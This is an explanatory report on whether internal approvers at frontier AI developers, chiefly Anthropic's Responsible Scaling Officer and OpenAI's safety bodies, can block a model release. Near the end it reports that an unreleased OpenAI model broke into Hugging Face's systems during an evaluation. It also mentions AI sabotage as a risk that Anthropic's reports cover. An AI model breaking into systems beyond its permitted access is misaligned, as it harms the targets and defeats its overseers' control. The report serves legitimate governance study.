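# Can an AI Developer's Own Risk Officer Stop a Release? Independence and Authority in Internal Approval

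## What an internal approver does, and what independence means

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model that helps a chemist or a programmer can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so before a release the developer has to judge whether the benefits justify the risks. Many developers have published a policy on how they assess and limit the most severe of these risks. The names of these policies vary, but the general term is frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

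Some developers also require a particular person or body inside the company to approve the judgement. An internal approver is anyone whose approval the company's rules require before it releases a model or takes some other risky step. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is one. Related posts existed earlier outside AI. Banks have chief risk officers, and EU law obliges many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the use of personal data and monitors it. These people have very different powers when they disagree with the chief executive, and their titles are a poor guide to those powers.

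### From testing to launch

Details vary by developer, but a model generally goes through testing, risk assessment, a recommendation and a decision before launch. Testing means running evaluations, which measure what the model can do and how it behaves. Schuett notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who build it, although a separate team or an outside organisation may test it again before release.

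Staff then combine the results with other information to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, this information includes outside research, expert advice and experience with models already in use, and staff estimate the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. If the developer then weighs the residual risk against the benefits in writing, this is called a risk-benefit determination.

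Safety staff recommend a course of action, and somebody decides. The answer need not be yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)

 describes the decision as covering whether, how and under what conditions a developer releases a system. An approver can therefore agree to a launch for selected customers only, or ask for tighter safeguards first.

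The approver usually becomes involved at the final decision and works from a document that other people wrote. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), subject experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for its weaknesses before it goes to the chief executive and the RSO. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A pause is extremely costly, as Schuett points out, so the staff who make these earlier decisions have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate, and builders may play down a worrying result without realising it. This argument rests on incentives rather than documented cases, but it explains why the approver's decision depends on the quality of the report.

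Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot take them back, so a refusal after that point achieves very little. Some risks also arise before any launch, when staff use a powerful new model inside the company, and an approver who reviews only public releases will miss them.

### Five powers

The differences between an approver's possible powers show when the approver objects and the chief executive wants to go on.

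The weakest right an approver can have is the right to be consulted, which means the company must ask for an opinion but may ignore it. Under Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports, the company consults its board but needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial interest in Anthropic.

Someone with the power to recommend proposes a course of action, which the decision-makers can reject. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has this role. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

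To co-sign is to approve a decision jointly with someone else, as Anthropic's chief executive and RSO do. A required second signature gives the co-signer a veto only if nobody can break a tie between the signers. If the rules let the chief executive settle a disagreement, the co-signer can strongly influence the decision but can't block it.

An approver with the power to delay can halt a decision until staff have dealt with the problem or a more senior person lifts the halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without fear of punishment. Pulling the cord gives somebody time to look at the problem before the line starts again.

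A veto is the power to stop a decision by refusing approval, so that nobody at the same level can go ahead anyway. Before a rocket launch, for example, each station reports its status, and a single "no-go" holds the launch even if the objector hasn't persuaded the others. A higher authority can sometimes overrule a veto. An officer's refusal may bind the chief executive, for instance, while the board keeps the right to overrule it.

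### Formal and real authority

All five powers are kinds of formal authority, the right to decide or take part in a decision as written in a policy, contract or law. Real authority is effective control over what the company decides, whoever holds the formal right. A person or group can have one without much of the other. For example, non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and Schuett warns that executives may tell them what they seem to want to hear. A board of these directors has the formal right to make the final decision, but the executives largely determine what it decides. An adviser with no right to stop anything, on the other hand, may have considerable real authority if the company's leaders fear the adviser's resignation.

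An approver's title and signature do not show that a refusal would hold. Suppose the approver concludes that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, but the chief executive disagrees and wants to launch. The test is whether the model stays unreleased and whether the approver still has the job a few months later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and ask companies to show either a real stop or a test under independent observation. A record of refusals is hard to interpret, because an approver who has never refused may be powerless, or may be so effective that staff fix problems before the file arrives. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give more weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge than to the number of stops.

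It can be difficult for outsiders to tell even what formal authority a risk officer has. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. On their criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer, the median score was 0% and the highest was Anthropic's 75%. These scores grade documents rather than conduct, so they could miss a forceful risk officer whose role isn't written down, or give credit for one who is described in detail but overruled every time.

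### The three lines model

Companies in many industries use the three lines model, a scheme for dividing responsibility for risk, to describe independence. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version. It issued the current text in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position* (2026). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged.

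The first line is the people who make and run the product and own its risks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) puts an AI company's research leads and product managers here, and gives ultimate responsibility to executives such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields, who support, monitor and challenge the product staff. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both groups and reports to the board. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it receives from the chief risk officer.

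An approver who also builds the product belongs to two lines of defense. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic passed the post of Responsible Scaling Officer from its chief technology officer to its chief science officer, both co-founders. In Schuett's scheme, executives in those two jobs own the risk, while the people who oversee it review risk assessments. An executive who does both has to challenge work for which they are also responsible.

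The model does not forbid this. Under the text that applied until July 2026, one person could hold both kinds of role, and the IIA described overseers of risk as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The arrangement may also help with some of the criticisms of the model that Schuett collects, including that risk specialists often lack the expertise to challenge product staff and may not notice that they see only what those staff choose to show them. A senior researcher is harder to fool, but may also badly want the AI model to succeed.

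A company also cannot solve the problem by handing the decision to internal audit, its most independent function. Auditors keep their independence by staying out of management decisions, and approving a release is a management decision. An auditor who signed off a launch could not later give the board a disinterested view of it. Auditors can, however, examine whether the approval process is real. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates, escalation and override controls among the things an audit could cover. The power to stop a launch has to lie with a manager whose independence is partial, with the board, or with somebody outside the company.

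It is uncertain how much the model achieves. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of internal auditors reported that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management commentator Norman Marks complains that the 2026 wording is so broad that information security and finance fall into two lines at once, and asks what board decision the model would change. The complaint has some force for an internal approver, because knowing which line the approver belongs to is of little use without knowing the terms on which that person holds the job.

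### Safeguards of independence

Eight of those terms seem likely to affect whether a refusal holds. Each has a plausible rationale, but a rationale is not evidence that the term works.

- Who appoints and removes the officer: a chief executive who can dismiss the officer can answer a refusal by finding a more agreeable successor.
- To whom the officer reports: an officer who answers only to the executive who wants the launch has nowhere to take an objection.
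- Pay and shareholding: an officer whose wealth depends on the company's valuation may bear part of the cost of refusing.
- Conflicting duties: an officer who also leads research or product work has to pass judgement on his or her own results.
- Access to information and staff: an officer who cannot order another test, or speak to engineers without their managers, depends on what other people put in the file.
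- What happens by default when approvers disagree: a refusal has immediate effect if the launch must wait for every signature, and much less if it goes ahead until somebody senior intervenes.
- Whether the company records dissent and people outside management see it: an executive may hesitate to overrule a written objection that the board or a regulator will read.
- Whether an outside body can step in: a regulator or trust with powers of its own could uphold a refusal that the officer could not sustain alone.

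Internal audit has several of these protections under the IIA model. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the team's resources and meets the head in private, and auditors have unrestricted access to people and data. An internal approver belongs to management and so may have none of these protections.

The details of each safeguard also matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to record a challenge before the decision, because an objection logged afterwards shows only that somebody heard it. They would also keep challengers' names out of the public summary, so that junior staff can object without suffering for it. The powers of outside bodies differ in their details too. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Such a review is useful to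 an officer in a dispute, but the right to request one does not in itself include the right to stop a launch.

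## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer: the power as written

The powers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) come from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. It took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Read literally, the policy requires the RSO's approval for some of the company's most important decisions. But it has no rule for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive, and it does not prevent the company from replacing an RSO who refuses approval.

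Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. The company covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents, so a launch that breached the policy would not necessarily break the law.

### From draft to decision

A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the dangers of its models. It covers every model the company has released to the public, and some used only internally that could pose a much greater risk than earlier models of either sabotage by the AI itself or runaway automated research. For each kind of catastrophe, staff describe what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The report must also contain a risk-benefit determination. The first was the February *Risk Report* (2026), and the company published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

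The chief executive and the RSO receive the draft along with colleagues' criticism of it. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and rule on any plans for development or release that follow from it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Sending the criticism along with the report is a useful protection because it lets directors and trustees read objections that the executives did not accept, though they normally read them after the decision. Outside reviewers, where there are any, get the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's, but has not promised to.

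METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined one section of the February report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic has a stricter procedure for decisions that rely on marginal risk, such as the argument that releasing a dangerous model makes little difference because rivals already sell similar ones. If such reasoning "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This is the strongest check in the policy, because a refusal by the LTBT's disinterested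 trustees would block approval.

The policy has no test for what counts as a major role. The RSO's duties include interpreting the policy, so the RSO could presumably decide this, at least at first. An RSO who was uneasy about a launch but unwilling to refuse it alone could classify the marginal-risk argument's role as major, which would pass the decision to the board and the trustees. An RSO who wanted the launch could classify the role as less than major to avoid passing the decision to them.

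### Whether joint approval is a veto

The wording of version 3.4 mostly supports the view that nobody can break a tie between the chief executive and the RSO, which would give the RSO a veto. The "CEO and RSO" make the final determination on a Risk Report, so on the ordinary meaning of "and", a report that the RSO refuses to sign lacks approval. The drafters used "or" where they wanted one party to be enough, in the rule that a report counts as significantly redacted if it is so "in the judgment of the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT".

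The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. On paper, then, a chief executive who wanted to remove the requirement for the RSO's signature would need the RSO's help to propose the change.

| Decision | Whose approval Anthropic needs |
|---|---|
| Risk Report, and plans that follow from it | Chief executive and RSO |
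| Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Board and LTBT, as well as the chief executive and RSO |
| "Relevant" development or deployment decision | RSO |
| Finding that a public report is significantly redacted | Any one of the RSO, chief executive, board or LTBT |
| Choice of outside reviewers | LTBT, with the board consulted |
| Change to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO, with the LTBT consulted |

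The argument that the RSO lacks a veto starts with what would happen after a refusal. If the chief executive disagreed with the RSO, the policy would not give either officer a casting vote, send the dispute to the board or require the launch to wait. Its drafters seem to have assumed that the two would agree. In most companies the chief executive settles disputes among staff unless a rule provides otherwise, and the RSO is "a designated member of staff". A chief executive who controls the designation could also end the dispute by choosing somebody else.

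The board might not hear about a refusal. The duty to send the decision to the directors and trustees arises after the two officers approve a report, so if the RSO withholds approval, no clause obliges anyone to tell them. The RSO could still tell them, and the company must regularly brief the LTBT on its risk analyses, but whether the directors heard about the dispute in time would depend on the people involved. The most natural reading is that the RSO can veto Risk Reports, but only while they hold the post.

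### Launches between reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report describes the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, and many will have been on the market for weeks or months. If the RSO refuses to approve a report, this delays the report and perhaps some future plans, but it does not withdraw a model.

The RSO's listed duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments", which is the important clause for a single launch. It does not mention the chief executive, so it arguably gives the RSO more power over a launch than over a Risk Report. But it is an item in a job description. Version 3.4 does not state that a model needs the RSO's approval to launch, and it does not define a "relevant" decision. Because the RSO interprets the policy, they could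 read the word broadly and insist on approving every major release, or read it narrowly and have few decisions to approve between reports.

If a launch went ahead over the RSO's objection, staff could report it as a breach of the policy. They would have a good case, but the company could answer that the decision was not a relevant one, or that the last Risk Report already covered it.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public. The policy applies its steps for criticism and executive approval to Risk Reports but not to these analyses. In a report on a single model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards. A Stress-Testing Team inside the company had access to the passages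 missing from the public version, so the report did have potential critics.

Anthropic's staff can start using a powerful model before any report covers it. Once the company determines that such a model could pose much greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must then discuss how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic has some procedure for reviewing models before internal deployment, since the August 2026 report has a section on such a review. Under version 3.4, however, the RSO would have a say before staff use the model only through the general duty to approve relevant decisions.

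### Gaps in the text

Version 3.4 has no rule on six matters that affect whether an RSO could sustain a refusal.

- Appointment: Anthropic promises to maintain the position, but does not specify who fills it.
- Removal: there are no grounds for dismissal, no notice period and no role for the board or the LTBT.
- Term: the RSO has no fixed period in office during which a replacement would need explaining.
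- Pay and shares: the RSO may own part of the company whose launch is in question.
- Other jobs: the RSO may also run the research that produced the model.
- Deadlock: if the RSO and the chief executive disagree, the policy has no next step.

An employment contract or board resolution may settle some of these points privately. But outsiders and staff deciding whether to support an RSO in a dispute cannot rely on terms they have not seen.

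Anthropic is much stricter with outside reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who carry out the review and everyone above them in that organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. An insider could hardly meet this standard, but Anthropic evidently accepts that money and personal relationships can distort a judgement about risk. It still applies no version of the rule to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose judgement counts for most.

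Sam McCandlish was the first RSO, and Jared Kaplan was the co-founder who took over in 2024. Version 3.4 does not name the holder.

Giving the post to a founder probably makes the officer less likely to refuse a release, but makes a refusal more likely to hold. Founders usually own large stakes in their companies, which gives them a financial reason not to refuse, and they may also be attached to their own research. However, a chief executive would find it much harder to dismiss or ignore a co-founder than a compliance officer hired from outside. A successor without a founder's standing would have only the authority written into the policy.

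The RSO's duties also overlap. The same person interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and receives complaints that the company has broken it.

### Safeguards around the officer

Anthropic's rules on complaints partly address this overlap. The previous generation of the policy let staff anonymously notify the RSO of a suspected breach. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, the recipients must include a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all complaints, including unsubstantiated ones. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally about possible violations.

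These rules mainly protect other people from the RSO. Version 3.4 has no matching requirement for a board member to receive complaints about the chief executive. Its promise to protect staff from retaliation covers those who report a breach, and it is unclear whether declining to sign counts as reporting one. A cautious RSO might therefore file a formal complaint as well.

Wide circulation is another safeguard. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance had to receive the full text. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Two hundred readers still make it difficult to hide a false statement about a model, especially as Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising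 safety concerns in public. But the policy does not require anyone to tell these readers if the RSO objected to the report.

About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in the policy. It could discover that a launch lacked the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, but its review does not cover whether the officer was right to approve a launch.

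An external review of a Risk Report does examine the substance. It is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version redacts information that matters to the overall risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. For less capable models, the LTBT can request a review. For highly capable ones, the RSO can trigger a review by judging that the redactions are significant, which is one of the few steps the RSO can take without anyone's agreement.

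Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. Such evaluators could help an RSO by independently confirming a worrying result, but they are not part of the approval procedure in version 3.4.

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it resolved the lateness by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapses were small and the company disclosed them voluntarily, but an RSO who relied on a rule to delay a launch could find that the company relaxed that rule too.

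### From a fixed rule to a judgement

The RSO has existed since the first version of the policy in September 2023, but the rules behind the post have changed a great deal. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 revision expanded the RSO's duties and introduced internal criticism of the company's assessments. It also dropped the requirement for the board to approve evaluations in advance, which was impractical because the best tests changed too often.

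Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version built around the commitment. Staff compared models with set thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. If they could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company then had to apply stronger safeguards or, until those were ready, reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means. The RSO could order a full assessment at any time, even for a model too similar to its predecessors to need one automatically.

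An RSO would have found a refusal easier to defend under these rules. The RSO only needed to point to a threshold, a missing safeguard and a public promise, not prove that the model would do more harm than good. But the promise was never absolute. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened the exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

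Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system in February 2026. The company now separates measures it will take regardless of what competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that, for future safeguards, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it might lower if rivals did less, but now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

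Two promises to delay highly capable models remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when competitors are close behind and their precautions are poor or unknown. An RSO who wants a delay then has no rule to cite and has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits.

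Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause voluntarily. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but has written that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

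### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was competition. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

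Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They reason that breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators, while a report that admits a high risk but defends the release will not attract the same attention. They are less concerned than they would otherwise be because they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more troubled by the broken commitments themselves, and asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how much the company had benefited from people who relied on those commitments.

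One of the GovAI suggestions would directly strengthen the RSO. Williams and Freund propose requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability level, and they expect the burden to be relatively low. A disputed launch of such a model would then reach the directors whether or not the chief executive wanted it to. Version 3.4 requires board approval only when marginal risk plays a major role.

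Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside review, so it is treating the practice as an experiment. It has since addressed part of the criticism by strengthening the LTBT, which can now start a review that the executives do not want.

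Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, defends it on different grounds. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company to pause or adopt very costly safeguards, which gave the people assessing the model a reason to find that it had not. A Risk Report does not automatically trigger such measures, so the people who write it can be candid. Karnofsky reported feeling this pressure at Anthropic, but he did not report any unreasonable decision that resulted from it.

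The argument is plausible. Two weeks before version 3 appeared, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like, and greater subjectivity leaves more room for a convenient answer.

The reports published since then also give Karnofsky some support. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had been sceptical of them, but found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company could have withheld. One such disclosure is the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same article says that Anthropic raised a risk rating because it was uncertain, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported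 "very low". It also says that Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. None of this proves that the reports are complete, and Mowshowitz's favourable view assumes that Anthropic is not silently omitting the worst.

Karnofsky's argument applies less well to the risk-benefit determination. The chief executive and the RSO still have to approve the report, and they could hardly sign a conclusion that the risks outweigh the benefits and then release the model anyway. An adverse conclusion would still be very damaging to the company. The pressure that used to fall on the finding about a model's capabilities may have moved to the weighing of its benefits, where the RSO has no threshold to check the answer against.

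## What other developers' policies and AI laws say about who decides

Under OpenAI's rules, if the safety advisers and the chief executive disagree about a launch, the chief executive decides, and only the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's rules do not say who decides in such a disagreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft leave the final decision to senior managers or internal councils. AI laws in the European Union and California require developers to explain how they control severe risks, and they also protect some staff who report dangers, but they do not give anyone inside the company a veto. China's ethics rules do require a committee to approve some research before it can start.

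### How OpenAI decides on a launch

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company has been revising it since August 2026. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and some systems that only its staff use. Before a launch, staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, uses the report to judge whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. In biology, for example, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat.

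For a High model, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the residual risk. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions if it considers the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone they have chosen, receives the recommendation and makes the final decision.

The SAG cannot delay a launch by withholding its opinion, because the framework lets the chief executive decide without the group and gives it no power to "filibuster". The chief executive also appoints the SAG's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, so a chief executive could replace a cautious member without dismissing anyone. The chair makes any final decision for the group, and could presumably recommend a launch that most members oppose.

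The SAG has more control over the earlier steps. In doubtful cases, it decides whether the framework applies to a model. It approves the threat models, the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and can ask for more intensive tests or an outside expert's opinion. These powers affect what the chief executive later has to decide. Once the SAG finds that a model has High capability, the framework forbids a launch until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a chief executive who wants to launch must decide whether the safeguards meet that standard.

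The framework is less clear about what happens if the SAG thinks the safeguards are insufficient and the chief executive thinks they are good enough. It requires adequate safeguards, but it also makes the chief executive responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The most natural reading is that the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are adequate. Employees can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation, so they could find out that the chief executive had overruled the group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but it does not promise to tell the public that the SAG was overruled.

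There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. One identifiable person is responsible for the launch and cannot blame a committee. Advisers may also be more candid if an adverse opinion does not automatically block a product, much as Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's risk reports. But candour is of little use if the chief executive can ignore it without consequences, and OpenAI's framework imposes few.

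The rule on Critical capability would give an objector more support because it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote the rule, it had no model with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first such model, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

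An adviser who wanted to stop work on a Critical model could cite this rule, which is firmer than Anthropic's conditional promises to delay. However, the chief executive can change it. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as its other recommendations. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes.

OpenAI also has weaker controls than Anthropic on arguments from marginal risk. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but the people who want the launch can decide whether OpenAI has met them. Anthropic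 requires approval from its board and trustees when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The strongest check on OpenAI's chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee. In a 2024 account of its safety practices, OpenAI reported that after a 90-day review it was adopting the committee's recommendations, including independent governance for safety and security. The committee had also examined the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether its o1 model was fit for launch, and the test results. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the new committee would have the authority to delay launches over safety concerns.

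The Preparedness Framework lets the SSC review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the SSC would be able to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted it. The chief executive cannot override this veto, and the SSC can use it without proof that anyone broke the rules.

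One weakness is that the framework lets a launch go ahead without the SSC's approval unless the directors intervene. Another is that it promises the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require the chief executive to report rejecting the SAG's advice. Directors who hear about a dispute a week after the launch can still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but by then many customers may depend on it.

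Most of this gap would close if a launch had to wait for the SSC to consider the matter whenever the chief executive rejected the SAG's recommendation. This rule would not give the advisers a veto or affect ordinary launches. Without it, the advisers have to approach the directors themselves. Some staff evidently regard the committee as the right place to go. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and the SAG because those bodies are responsible for safety. They wrote it after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026.

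### OpenAI's new rules in 2026

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework covers smaller harms, including single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework focuses on harms to thousands of people or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

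Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, drawing on the SAG's recommendations and, where appropriate, on outside experts. It also lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold, which could help an objector after a launch. For example, if OpenAI justified a release by saying its monitoring would catch most attempts at misuse, and the monitoring then missed many of them, staff could cite that justification when asking the company to reconsider.

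The justification differs from Anthropic's risk-benefit determination because it concerns only whether the risk is acceptable. Formally, a large medical or commercial benefit cannot make up for an unacceptable risk, but benefits may still influence what executives regard as acceptable without the executives having to state them.

The framework does not name the person who accepts the risk, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details. It gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models there. OpenAI presents material changes to that board and to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval.

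OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after two events in the summer. Its tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level, and an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it had not been monitoring it. An approver who reviewed only models that were ready for release would have had no chance to object.

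#### Vetoes over training

In September 2026 OpenAI extended its controls to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The company's eventual aim is a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

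The procedure is more demanding than the one for launches. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a team member who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, independently estimates the risk, and sets out the results in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The SSC has access to the safety case, and auditors have enough access to check it.

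These are the clearest internal vetoes in OpenAI's published rules, but they apply to training runs rather than releases. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The reported terms include neither protection for a leader who uses the veto nor a rule on whether the chief executive could lift it.

Two of the three named reviewers lead research, so they have a professional interest in the run. Their vetoes are still useful because a chief scientist may spot a technical danger that others miss, but the head of safety is the reviewer most likely to object on safety grounds alone. That post may have become less independent. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* in July 2026 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. If that executive casts the safety veto,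 they will have to weigh the speed of the research against its dangers.

Under the procedure, leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to take it seriously. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. This rule means a busy organisation has to act to continue, when normally an objector would have to persuade it to stop.

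#### Reviews before internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

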